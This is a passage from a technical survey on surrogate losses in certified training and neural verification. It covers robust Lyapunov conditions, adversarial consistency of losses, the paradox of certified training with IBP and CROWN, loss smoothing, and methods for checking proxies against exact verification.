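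PLNet did best on the pendulum, but on path tracking a much simpler quadratic function gave more than twice PLNet's area after expansion. These results are promising for structured networks, but two systems of two variables each are too few to settle the case. Shi and colleagues certified an area of 505 for a pendulum with the same parameters in the same box, compared with 132 for PLNet before expansion. This is probably because their violation includes the term $E(x)$, which lets the certified set extend to the edge of the box.

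In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) limit how fast both networks can change. In principle, this doesn't exclude any Lyapunov function on a bounded region, because multiplying $V$ by a small constant lowers its slope and preserves the decrease condition. They use the limit to derive bounds on the networks' second and third derivatives, which speed up branch and bound. If only the slope is bounded, halving a cell's width halves the error of the bound. With a bound on the second derivative, the verifier can extrapolate from the slope at the cell's centre, and halving the width then cuts the error to a quarter. They tested the approach on six systems, including a cart and pole, a planar quadrotor and a robot arm.

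### Errors in the model of the system

A Lyapunov certificate applies only to the equations the developer gave the verifier. Shi et al. and Li et al. both assume the dynamics are known. If the true coefficient in the cubic example is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the region of attraction ends at 0.632 instead of 0.707. A state at 0.7, inside the certified range, then moves to 0.763 and diverges.

In their discrete-time proofs, Shi and colleagues, like Ledesma Martin and Pauli, mostly approximate the motion in steps of 0.05 seconds, so the proofs cover neither the approximation error nor what happens between steps. A continuous-time proof avoids both problems but requires a controller that reacts instantly. Large certified regions can also extend beyond the range where the equations are realistic. In an example from Li and colleagues, the training box for a planar quadrotor grew to include rotation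 at 88.8 radians per second, or about 14 turns per second, although their equations for this drone leave out air resistance.

Wei and colleagues include such errors in the condition. They let an unknown disturbance $d$ act on the system through a matrix $G_d$ and require only a known limit on its size, $\|d\|_2 \le \epsilon(x)$, which may depend on the state. The worst disturbance pushes the state in the direction that raises $V$ fastest, so the condition for continuous time becomes

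$$\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) + \|\nabla V(x)^\top G_d\|_2\ \epsilon(x) < 0 .$$

This condition requires no search over disturbances, and training can use it like the ordinary condition. In the cubic example, a limit of $0.1|x|$ covers the error in the coefficient and correctly reduces the certified range to 0.632.

If the disturbance doesn't vanish at the equilibrium, the state can't settle there exactly. When the disturbance is bounded by a constant 0.05, the cubic map is certain to move the state inwards only while $|x|$ is between about 0.102 and 0.650. The certificate then guarantees that for every trajectory starting within 0.650, $|x|$ eventually falls close to 0.102 or below and stays there. Wei and colleagues prove this property, called ultimate boundedness, instead of convergence.

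A developer who has no equations for a system can train a controller from measurements of it. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for a controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height, and dReal proves the Lyapunov conditions on a bounded set of states. The proof's validity for the real system depends on the data and on the assumptions that link them to that system, so the developer still needs a defensible limit on the remaining error.

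## When lowering the surrogate lowers the exact quantity

Training can lower a surrogate without improving the exact quantity for two reasons. The first is that the model that minimises the surrogate may not minimise the exact quantity. Even perfect optimisation then leads to the wrong model, so a different loss is needed. The second is that the same model may minimise both, but gradient descent gets stuck before reaching it. In that case, the surrogate should be replaced with a loss that is easier to descend, even if it is a looser bound.

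### Consistent losses

A classifier with two labels, $+1$ and $-1$, can output a score $f(x)$ and predict $+1$ if the score is positive. Its error, the share of examples it gets wrong, has no useful gradient. Training therefore minimises the average of a loss $\phi(\alpha)$, where $\alpha = y f(x)$ is the score multiplied by the true label $y$. A common choice is the logistic loss $\phi(\alpha) = \ln(1 + e^{-\alpha})$, which is the cross-entropy for two classes.

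A loss is *consistent* if, for every sequence of models, the error approaches its minimum whenever the average loss approaches its minimum. A convex loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at $\alpha = 0$ with a negative slope there, a known result that Frank (2025) restates in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. The logistic loss has slope $-1/2$ at zero, so it is consistent.

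The definition refers to sequences because training only gets close to the minimum. *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses* (Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with a classifier that may abstain. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 1/4 for abstaining, and 0 for a right answer. The surrogate for a score $u$ and label $y = \pm 1$ is $(1 - uy)^2 + |u|$, and the classifier abstains only if $u$ is exactly 0. When both labels are equally likely, the expected surrogate is $1 + u^2 + |u|$. This is smallest at $u = 0$, where the classifier abstains, which is the best choice. But a score of 0.001 has an expected surrogate of about 1.001, almost the minimum, and the classifier then guesses a label, with an average loss of 1/2.

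Rounding off the corner at $u = 0$ fixes this loss. Different label probabilities then have different best scores, so the classifier can abstain over a range of scores. Khurana and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, checking the minima is enough to establish consistency for convex, differentiable losses with a single score. It is not enough with several scores, but they give a stricter condition on the minima that guarantees consistency.

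### Why convex losses fail under attack

Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss to lower the adversarial error, the share of examples that the model misclassifies under some allowed perturbation. A loss that is consistent for ordinary error may not be consistent for adversarial error.

Suppose that both labels are equally common, and that the examples of each are spread evenly over the same ball of radius $\epsilon$. The input then contains no information about the label. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong half the time, and no attack can make it worse, so the lowest possible adversarial error is 1/2. Now take the classifier

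$$f_n(x) = \begin{cases} -1/n & \text{if } x = 0,\\ \phantom{-}1/n & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every point in the ball is within $\epsilon$ of the centre. An attacker can therefore move any example labelled $+1$ to the centre, where the score is negative, and any example labelled $-1$ to a point off the centre, where the score is positive. The adversarial error is 1 for every $n$. However, the worst-case loss on every example is only $\phi(-1/n)$, which approaches $\phi(0)$ as $n$ grows. For a convex loss, $\phi(0)$ is the lowest average that any classifier can reach on these data, because

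$$\tfrac12\big(\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha)\big) \ge \phi(0).$$

With the logistic loss and $n = 100$, the surrogate (the average worst-case loss) is 0.698, within 1% of its minimum of 0.693, although an attack succeeds on every example. The single exceptional point is not essential, since a continuous network with a narrow dip below zero at the centre would have the same adversarial error.

The failure arises because a convex loss makes a score of zero optimal when both labels are equally likely, and a tiny change in the input can flip the sign of a score near zero. A surrogate can fail this way even if it is an upper bound on the exact quantity. The worst-case logistic loss divided by $\ln 2$ is never smaller than the adversarial error, but its minimum here is 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

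To be adversarially consistent for every data distribution, a loss has to make committing to one label cheaper than a score of zero:

$$\inf_\alpha\ \tfrac12\big(\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha)\big) < \phi(0).$$

No convex loss can satisfy this condition, but Frank gives two nonconvex losses that do. The ramp-shaped margin loss, $\phi_\rho(\alpha) = \min(1, \max(0, 1 - \alpha/\rho))$, equals 1 for negative $\alpha$ and falls linearly to 0 at $\alpha = \rho$. A score of zero gives a loss of 1, while committing to one label gives an average loss of 1/2. In the ball example, $f_n$ has an average loss of 1 for every $n$, twice the minimum, so it is no longer nearly optimal under this loss. The shifted sigmoid, $\phi_\tau(\alpha) = 1/(1 + e^{\alpha - \tau})$ with $\tau > 0$, works the same way. With $\tau = 1$, a score of zero gives a loss of 0.73, while committing gives an average loss close to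 1/2. The shift is necessary because with $\tau = 0$ the average loss is exactly 1/2 for every $\alpha$.

These losses are harder to minimise. The ramp is flat wherever $\alpha$ is negative, so an example that the attack has flipped contributes no gradient. At $\alpha = -10$, the shifted sigmoid with $\tau = 1$ has a slope of about $-0.00002$, compared with almost $-1$ for the logistic loss. Training may therefore be unable to reach the minimum, even if a developer switched to these losses to correct it.

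Convex losses fail only on rather unusual data. If the data have a probability density, a convex loss that is consistent for ordinary error is also adversarially consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. It is not unique in the ball example, because "always $+1$" and "always $-1$" do equally well. When two classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same variance and means a distance $D$ apart, these losses are adversarially consistent if $\epsilon$ is below $D/2$. They fail when $\epsilon$ is $D/2$ or more, because the attacker can then shift the two classes on top of each other.

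### How fast the error falls

Consistency concerns only the limit, so Frank also bounds the adversarial error before training gets there. Suppose that after an optimal attack, the likelier label at almost every input has a probability of at least $p$. Let $C_\phi(p)$ be the smallest value of $p\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-p)\,\phi(-\alpha)$ over all $\alpha$. If $C_\phi(p) < \phi(0)$, then

$$\text{excess adversarial error} \;\le\; \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0) - C_\phi(p)}\cdot \text{excess surrogate},$$

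where "excess" means the distance above the lowest possible value. For losses that are adversarially consistent on all data, $p = 1/2$ always works. The ramp loss has a sharper bound of its own, and so does any data set on which some classifier has zero adversarial error. Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following factors:

| Loss | Data | Excess error is at most the excess surrogate times |
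|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Any | 1 |
| Shifted sigmoid, $\tau = 1$ | Any | 11 |
| Logistic | Some classifier has zero adversarial error | 1.4 |
| Logistic | $p = 0.75$ | 20 |
| Logistic | $p = 0.55$ | 520 |

For the logistic loss, the factor grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1/2, where consistency fails. Developers can rarely compute $p$, since it describes the data after an optimal attack, and Frank leaves open which properties of the original data guarantee a given value. The constants may also be larger than necessary. Changes of $2/255$ leave almost every object in a photograph recognisable, so image classifiers are probably closest to the case of zero adversarial error.

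The bounds are stated for the true worst-case loss. For data with zero achievable adversarial error, the guarantee still holds if the loss is computed with IBP, which gives an upper bound on the true loss, because a larger loss can only make the guarantee looser. The guarantee does not hold with PGD, because PGD gives only a lower bound on the loss.

### Tighter bounds can train worse models

Gradient descent may not find a good minimum even when one exists. For perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, Jovanović and colleagues trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with five different upper bounds and certified each network with the bound used to train it. Tightness is again the area under the curve of certified images against radius.

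| Training bound | Tightness | Certified accuracy | Free of jumps | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | No |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | No |

hBox handles affine layers exactly but gives each unstable ReLU the same constant limits as IBP. The loosest bound trained the best network, a pattern that Jovanović and colleagues call the paradox of certified training. IBP also came first in four of their five other comparisons, which covered four image datasets in all. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

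They prove that with a perfect optimiser, a bound that is strictly tighter on every network could not do worse. At the weights where the looser bound certifies the most images, the tighter one certifies all of those images too, so its best possible result is at least as good. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP in this sense, yet training with it gave a certified accuracy 3.1 points lower. This suggests that the optimiser is responsible but doesn't quite prove it, because the theorem compares the highest certified accuracy that any weights could reach, while training minimises an average loss, which may be lowest at different weights.

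### Jumps and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues trace the difficulty to two properties of the bounds. One is *continuity*, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the bound only slightly. CROWN lacks it because it bounds each unstable ReLU from below by one of two lines and switches abruptly between them. They demonstrate the effect on a network with a single parameter $w$ and an input $x$ between $-1$ and 1:

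$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1 .$$

The input to the ReLU lies between $w - 1$ and $w + 1$. If $w$ is between $-1$ and 0, at least half of this interval is negative, so CROWN uses 0 as the lower line, which gives $y \ge 1$. If $w$ is between 0 and 1, CROWN uses $x + w$, whose smallest value is $w - 1$, which gives $y \ge w$. The bound drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ passes zero, although the true minimum of $y$ is 1 on both sides. IBP gives the exact minimum in both cases.

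The slope is zero at $w = -0.01$, so the gradient does not show that the bound will get worse by a whole unit if another part of the loss pushes $w$ slightly to the right. hBox has a different kind of jump. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$, computed by two separate units, its lower bound approaches $-2$ as $w$ rises towards 1. At $w = 1$ both units become stable, and the bound jumps to the correct value of 0. In a large network, every unstable unit can cause such jumps, and back-substitution accumulates them.

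The other property is *sensitivity*, which describes how complicated the bound becomes as the first layer's weights move a distance $\delta$ along the gradient. With IBP, the bound is piecewise linear in $\delta$. DeepZ and CROWN use lines of slope $u/(u-l)$, where both limits depend on $\delta$, so every further layer combines ratios of polynomials into ratios of higher degree. Jovanović and colleagues define the sensitivity as the highest degree that can occur. It is 1 for IBP and hBox, and up to

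$$2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1}$$

for DeepZ and CROWN, where $M$ is the number of units per layer and $B$ grows with depth. With three affine layers, two ReLU layers between them and 100 units in each, $B = 1$ and the degree can reach 60,000. Functions of high degree can have many local minima where gradient descent stops. But the degree is only an upper limit, and a high-degree function with small coefficients can be almost straight.

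The comparison of five bounds can't show by itself that these properties cause the problem, because IBP is the only bound that has both and is also the loosest. Jovanović and colleagues therefore loosened IBP deliberately. In one version, they widened every interval by a constant $\omega$ at each end. In another, the extra width rose gradually from 0 to $\omega$ and then dropped back to 0, repeating $F$ times per unit. The second version is always tighter, but it has jumps. Average certified accuracy over four runs was:

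| Extra width $\omega$ | Constant, no jumps | $F = 1$ | $F = 100$ | $F = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.0% | 83.1% | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% |

When there were only a few jumps, the benefit of the extra tightness outweighed their harm, but many large jumps ruined training. The 11.3% in the last row is about what a network scores by labeling every image as the digit 1. However, this construction also multiplies the slope of each limit between jumps by $1 + \omega F$, which is 1,001 for $\omega = 1$ and $F = 1000$. If training used that slope, part of the damage may have come from very large gradients rather than the jumps.

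The tight bounds were difficult to repair. Using $x$ as CROWN's lower line for all unstable units removes the abrupt choice, but it loosens the bound and adds a new jump where a unit switches off. Extending the same line to units that are always off removes this jump too, but makes the bound much looser. Both variants trained worse networks than CROWN, and none of the modified bounds tested outperformed IBP.

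### A closer approximation is not always better

IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it. De Palma and colleagues tested whether the best training loss is a mixture of the two that lies as close as possible to the true value. They used three adjustable mixtures, MTL-IBP, SABR and CC-IBP, on CIFAR-10. For each mixture, they trained networks at five settings on 80% of the training images and validated them on the rest.

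Since they couldn't compute the true worst-case loss, they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each score difference and calculated a loss from the resulting bounds. This loss is still an upper bound on the worst case, but it is much tighter than the IBP bound. They computed it for 100 validation images and compared it with the loss used in training. The best model was the one with the smallest sum of ordinary loss and branch-and-bound loss.

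The model whose training loss came closest to the branch-and-bound loss was not always the best. At a radius of $2/255$, training losses above the branch-and-bound loss gave better models, while at $8/255$ training losses below it did. The result at $2/255$ is more informative because the branch-and-bound loss is never below the true worst case, so a training loss above it is at least as far above the true worst case. At $8/255$, the true worst case could be well below the branch-and-bound loss, and a training loss between the two might still approximate it well.

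A hundred images and one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are enough to refute the assumption that the accuracy of the approximation determines the result. A likely reason is that the loss affects more than the worst case on the current images. Raising the weight on IBP also makes the network easier to verify and lowers its clean accuracy, and the weight that best balances these effects need not be the one at which the loss best approximates the worst case.

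### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local minima are what spoil the tight bounds, then removing them should reverse the paradox. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at each set of weights with its average over random changes to the weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta + \xi)\big], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

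They prove that the averaged loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable even if $L$ has jumps, provided that $L$ does not grow too fast.

CROWN's bound in the one-parameter network shows the effect. Treat the bound as a loss to be lowered: it equals 1 for $w \le 0$ and $w$ for $w > 0$. Starting from $w = 0.5$ with a step size of 0.2, gradient descent lowers the value to 0.3 and then 0.1. The next step lands at $w = -0.1$, where the value is 1 and the slope is zero, so training stops at the worst value it has seen. The slope of the smoothed version is

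$$L_\sigma'(w) = \Phi(w/\sigma) - \frac{1}{\sigma}\, q(w/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $q$ is its density. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the slope at $w = -0.1$ is about $-2.3$, which pushes $w$ back across the jump towards the smoothed minimum at $w \approx 0.17$. With $\sigma = 1$, the smoothed minimum moves to $w \approx -0.30$, where the original value is 1. Too much smoothing therefore leads to the wrong side of the jump.

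In a real network the average has to come from samples, and Balauca and colleagues test two ways of estimating its gradient. Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE) draws random changes $\xi_i$, evaluates the loss at $\theta + \xi_i$ and $\theta - \xi_i$, and adds up the $\xi_i$ weighted by the differences. It needs no gradient of the loss. Randomised gradient smoothing (RGS) averages ordinary gradients at a few randomly changed weights, two in their experiments. They certified every network with the same complete verifier. A small network on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, had the following certified accuracy:

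| Training bound | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| CROWN | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With either method, training with the tightest bound produced the best network, as one would expect if the shape of the loss had been the obstacle. The gain over ordinary IBP training is only 0.65 points here. It is larger on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, where a network with 1.25 million weights reached 59.34% certified accuracy with CROWN and RGS, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP, and also had higher clean accuracy.

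The paradox does not hold for every network and radius. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network with 281,000 weights, CROWN with ordinary gradients certified 53.16%, compared with 45.36% for IBP. Adding RGS raised CROWN's result to 54.91%, so most of the improvement over IBP came without smoothing. At the large radius of $8/255$ on CIFAR-10, CROWN with RGS certified only 25.25%, compared with 29.12% for IBP. Starting from IBP-trained weights raised CROWN with RGS to 29.25%, still slightly below MTL-IBP at 29.62%. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large perturbations require the stronger regularisation that IBP provides.

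PGPE is far too slow for most uses. Training a network of about 5,000 weights took 304 GPU-hours with 256 loss evaluations per step and 1,192 GPU-hours with 1,024 evaluations. The longer run started from an attack-trained network and raised its certified accuracy from 94.02% to 94.50%. RGS is up to 40 times faster than PGPE and needs only twice the compute of ordinary training with the same bound. The remaining obstacle is CROWN, whose compute grows with the square of the network's depth. Balauca and colleagues could not apply CROWN to the 17-million-weight network on which MTL-IBP does better still, so the best overall results at $2/255$ still come from MTL-IBP, which mixes a loose bound with attacks.

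### Gradients that belong to a different loss

RGS has a further weakness, which Balauca and colleagues acknowledge. If the loss has jumps, the average of its gradients differs from the gradient of its average. In the one-parameter example, the ordinary slope is 0 to the left of the jump and 1 to the right, so the average slope is $\Phi(w/\sigma)$, which is positive everywhere. RGS would therefore keep moving $w$ to the left, past the jump to where the loss is 1, while the true gradient of the smoothed loss would push it back to the right. The theorem about smoothed losses thus doesn't fully explain why RGS works on real networks. It may work there because the jumps matter less than the continuous part of the loss.

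The same mistake can affect any surrogate that contains random choices or thresholds. *Differentiable Integer Programming is not Differentiable* (Sornwanee, 2026) gives a simple example. A number $\varepsilon$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the loss is $x$ if $\varepsilon \le x$ and 0 otherwise. The average loss is $x \cdot x = x^2$, with slope $2x$. Automatic differentiation returns 1 if $\varepsilon \le x$ and 0 otherwise, which averages to $x$, half the correct slope. The missing half comes from draws whose loss jumps from 0 to $x$ as $x$ increases, and no single draw's gradient includes that jump.

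Sornwanee found this error in a published method that trains a neural network to solve integer programs, whose variables must all be whole numbers. Suppose $x$ must be 0 or 1 and satisfy $x \le 0.95$, so only 0 is allowed. The method replaces $x$ with the probability of choosing 1 and minimises a surrogate for the constraint violation. The surrogate is lowest at a probability of about 0.67, where the sampled answer breaks the constraint about two times out of three. But the method's incorrect gradient always pushes the probability towards 0, which is the right answer.

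In this case the error happened to help. But Sornwanee shows that with two variables the updates are in general not the gradient of any loss, so the usual convergence results for gradient descent do not apply. The method's reviewers nevertheless described it as gradient descent, and at least one later paper copied this mistake.

Some methods, such as SAM, deliberately leave out part of the gradient. A developer should still know which terms are missing, because any guarantee about the surrogate's minimum applies only if training descends the surrogate.

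### Practical rules

- Use cross-entropy if the classes remain distinguishable after the strongest allowed attack. If they overlap, track adversarial error separately and look for attacked examples with scores near zero. One option then is to train with cross-entropy first and switch to a shifted sigmoid later, when fewer examples lie on its flat part.
- Train with IBP or a mixture of IBP and attacks, and keep the tighter bounds for verification, where jumps in the weights do no harm because the weights are fixed.
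- Try CROWN with RGS if the network is small enough and the perturbations are small. Run CROWN without smoothing as well, to see whether smoothing is worth doubling the cost. For larger perturbations, start from IBP-trained weights.
- Choose the amount of smoothing by plotting the loss along its gradient direction. On one small network, Balauca and colleagues found that $\sigma = 10^{-6}$ left a bad local minimum in place, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ removed it, and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ made the loss almost flat.
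- Select between surrogates by training a model with each and comparing the models on validation data, using the tightest check available. The values of two different surrogates are not comparable with each other.
- Compare the gradient with finite differences of the average loss, using many random draws. In Sornwanee's example at $x = 0.5$, the average loss rises from 0.2401 at 0.49 to 0.2601 at 0.51, a slope of 1, while automatic differentiation averages 0.5. A test on a single draw would find no discrepancy 98% of the time.

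## Checking the surrogate against the exact quantity

The way a surrogate is built determines on which side it can err, but not how often it errs on the models a developer actually trains. To find that out, the developer has to compare it with the exact quantity, wherever someone can establish the exact answer. A sensible order is:

1. Compute the exact quantity on instances small enough to allow it.
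2. On the real model, bracket the exact quantity between a strong attack and a verifier, and report unresolved cases separately.
3. Count false passes and false alarms.
4. Test whether the surrogate ranks models in the same order as the exact quantity.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on models trained against the surrogate.
6. Run a final check that played no part in training or tuning.

### Small instances

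A developer can check the surrogate on any instance small enough for the exact calculation to finish. To make an instance small enough, the developer can use a smaller network, let only a few pixels change, or reduce the perturbation radius until most units are stable. The exact answer is then known for every input. Wong and colleagues checked PGD this way on their MNIST networks.

For Jacobian penalties this step is easy, because finding the eigenvalues of a 100-by-100 matrix takes milliseconds. The difficulty lies in choosing the matrices. Suppose a developer tests the squared Frobenius norm divided by the dimension $d$ on random matrices whose entries are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. For large matrices of this kind, a standard result called the circular law implies

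$$\rho(J) \approx \sqrt{\|J\|_F^2/d}\,,$$

so the penalty would look almost perfect. But a 100-dimensional matrix with one eigenvalue of 4 and 99 zeros gets a score of only 0.16. The test set should therefore include Jacobians from trained models and some matrices that the developer has built to be unstable.

IBP bounds get looser with depth, so a low false-alarm rate on a three-layer network is weak evidence that the rate will be low on a ten-layer one. Measuring the rate at three or four network sizes at least shows whether it rises or falls as networks grow.

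### Bracketing the real model

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. It can be bounded by running an attack on the real model to find counterexamples and a verifier to prove that some inputs have none. Suppose that out of 1,000 test inputs, the verifier proves 620 robust, the attack breaks 250 (including any that the model gets wrong without an attack), and the verifier times out on the other 130. Robust accuracy is then between 62% and 75%.

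The lower figure is the certified accuracy, which counts timeouts as failures, while the upper figure counts them as successes. The developer should report both, along with the time limit. The range describes only these 1,000 inputs. For new inputs from the same source, sampling error widens the range by about three points at each end.

Timeouts can change which of two models looks better. Ladner and colleagues describe several networks trained with MTL-IBP and checked with α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, the verifier proved 66.04% of images robust for a standard seven-layer network and timed out on 6.58%. For a version with wider layers, it proved 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. The standard network's certified accuracy is therefore almost six points higher. But the images that timed out may also be robust, so the standard network's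 robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wider network's between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wider network could be more robust but harder to verify.

A weak verifier makes this problem worse. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations for the same task, then used CROWN to get lower bounds and an attack to get upper bounds. The bounds were 53.21% and 57.50% for the IBP network, and 50.09% and 68.76% for the MTL-IBP network, so IBP would rank first on the CROWN results alone. But De Palma and colleagues certified 63.24% using complete verification on their own network with this MTL-IBP configuration, well above the IBP network's upper bound.

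If the bracket is too wide to be useful, the developer can run the verifier for much longer on a random sample of the unresolved inputs. Suppose it runs ten times as long on 20 of the 130, and 12 turn out robust, 3 break and 5 stay unresolved. Scaling these shares up to all 130 gives an estimated range of about 70% to 73%, with a sampling error of roughly three points. The proved range is still 62% to 75%, narrowed slightly by the 15 inputs that the longer runs settled. α,β-CROWN can also return its bounds as numbers (Li et al.). Recording these for each unresolved input separates cases where the violation could be at most 0.01 from cases where it could be as high as 5.

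Other exact conditions need different tools to prove and refute them. For a controller, a verifier can prove the condition, and a trajectory that diverges or a state where $V$ rises refutes it. For a fixed point, a Jacobian norm below 1 proves stability. The power method estimates the spectral radius directly, and Bai and colleagues used it as an occasional check.

### False passes, false alarms and unresolved cases

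Now suppose that the developer runs a proxy on the same 1,000 inputs and gets these counts:

| | Proved robust | Broken | Unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy accepts | 589 | 12 | 90 | 691 |
| Proxy rejects | 31 | 238 | 40 | 309 |
| Total | 620 | 250 | 130 | 1,000 |

The false-pass rate is the share of failing inputs that the proxy accepts. It is $12/250 = 4.8\%$ on the resolved cases, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5% to 8%. The false-alarm rate is the share of robust inputs that the proxy rejects, which here is $31/620 = 5.0\%$.

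Even if the proxy had accepted none of the 250 broken inputs, its false-pass rate could still be above zero. A proxy with a false-pass rate of $p$ accepts none of 250 broken inputs with probability $(1-p)^{250}$, which falls to 5% at $p \approx 1.2\%$, so the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 1.2%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of broken inputs, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 broken inputs with no false passes.

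The unresolved inputs could change these rates a great deal. In the worst case for the false-pass rate, all 90 unresolved inputs that the proxy accepted are failures and the 40 that it rejected are robust. The rate is then

$$\frac{12 + 90}{250 + 90} = 30\% .$$

In the best case, the 90 are robust and the 40 are failures, so the false-pass rate is $12/290 = 4.1\%$. By the same reasoning, the false-alarm rate lies between 4.4% and 10.8%. The limit of 1.2% applies only to failures that the attack can find. A proxy that accepted none of the 250 broken inputs could still have a false-pass rate of $90/340$, or 26%, if it accepted the same 90 unresolved inputs.

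The true false-pass rate is probably above 4.8%, because the unresolved inputs are not a random sample. An input tends to stay unresolved when its margin is small or its counterexample is hard to find, and the proxy is also more likely to be wrong on such inputs. If the proxy is the loss under PGD and the developer uses the same PGD attack to find broken inputs, the measured false-pass rate is zero by construction. The attack used in the bracket therefore has to be stronger than the one in the proxy, or at least work differently.

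Someone who uses the proxy to accept inputs also needs to know what share of the accepted inputs the model fails on. Here that share is between $12/691$ and $102/691$, or 1.7% and 14.8%. It depends on both the model and the proxy. If the error rates were still 4.8% and 5.0% but the model failed on 80% of all inputs, it would fail on about 17% of the accepted ones. The developer should therefore recalculate the share for every new model.

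A Lyapunov condition either holds or fails for a given controller, so measuring the surrogate's error rates requires testing many controllers. Alternatively, the developer can divide the state space into boxes and compare the surrogate with the verifier on each box.

### Does the surrogate rank models correctly?

A surrogate with many false alarms can still be useful for choosing between models if it puts them in the right order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the $n$ models by the surrogate and by the exact quantity, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of model $i$. Without ties, the correlation is

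$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which is 1 for identical orders and $-1$ for opposite ones. With five models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.9, while swapping the best and the worst gives $-0.6$. The developer should also note how much worse the surrogate's favourite is than the truly best model, since this is the loss from trusting the surrogate.

A surrogate that agrees well with the exact quantity on existing models may not agree as well once developers use it to train or select new ones. Suppose that the surrogate equals the true violation plus an independent error, and that both vary across models with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the surrogate and the true violation is then 0.71. If a developer trains 1,000 such models and keeps the one with the lowest surrogate, its surrogate will be about 4.6 below average, but its true violation will be only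 about 2.3 below average, because the other half of the apparent improvement is error. The model with the lowest true violation would have been about 3.2 below average.

Gradient descent searches far more thoroughly than picking from 1,000 models, so the effect can be larger. In catastrophic overfitting, for example, the one-step loss tracks the loss under PGD closely until the collapse. The developer should repeat the bracket and the table of errors on saved checkpoints throughout training, as well as on the finished model. The developer should also compare the finished models themselves, because De Palma and colleagues found that the closest approximation to the exact loss did not always train the best model.

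The last check should use a method and data that were not used in training. If training used PGD on the cross-entropy, the final attack could maximise score differences or use no gradients, which also guards against gradient masking. If training used IBP bounds, the final check could use a complete verifier. Any check that a developer uses repeatedly to choose between models gradually becomes part of the optimisation. One of Pan's collapsed networks, for example, still scored well on the validation check that he used to trigger resets. Developers should therefore keep one attack and one set of inputs unused until the end.

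### Certified training under fair comparison

Research on certified training provides a large test of these steps, because many groups had published methods and compared them under different conditions. *CTBENCH* (2024) implemented the main methods in one library, with the same training schedules and certification method, and tuned them systematically. Almost all of them did better than originally reported, and the advantage of the recent methods shrank considerably. Much of the apparent progress had come from comparing well-tuned new methods with badly tuned old ones.

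Kaulen and colleagues object that *CTBENCH* still picks a single configuration for each method and tunes for certified accuracy alone. Every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing single configurations depends on which trade-off each research group chose. Kaulen and colleagues compare Pareto fronts instead. A configuration is on the front if no other configuration is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

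The search for the fronts covered all the important settings together, including the learning rate, the training radius, the attack and each method's balance between losses. An optimiser proposed 100 configurations in each of three runs, so each method had 300 trials per task. Running a complete verifier on every trial would have been impractical. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, verification took an average of 47 seconds per image, or 131 hours for the 10,000 test images, so verifying 300 networks would take about four and a half years.

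The search therefore used a proxy, the share of images that incomplete verifiers could certify. It ran IBP first, then CROWN-IBP on the images IBP could not certify, then CROWN on those that remained. All three methods are sound, so the proxy never overstates certified accuracy. After the search, Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image on the configurations the proxy had placed on the front. When several configurations were nearly identical, they verified only one.

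They also measured how well the proxy ranked these finalists. The table gives the rank correlation with complete verification, and the number of configurations:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.74 (11) | 1.00 (13) | 0.62 (9) |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 (10) | 1.00 (8) | 0.70 (5) |
| SABR | 0.67 (11) | 0.84 (12) | 0.39 (7) |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 (10) | 0.98 (12) | 1.00 (2) |

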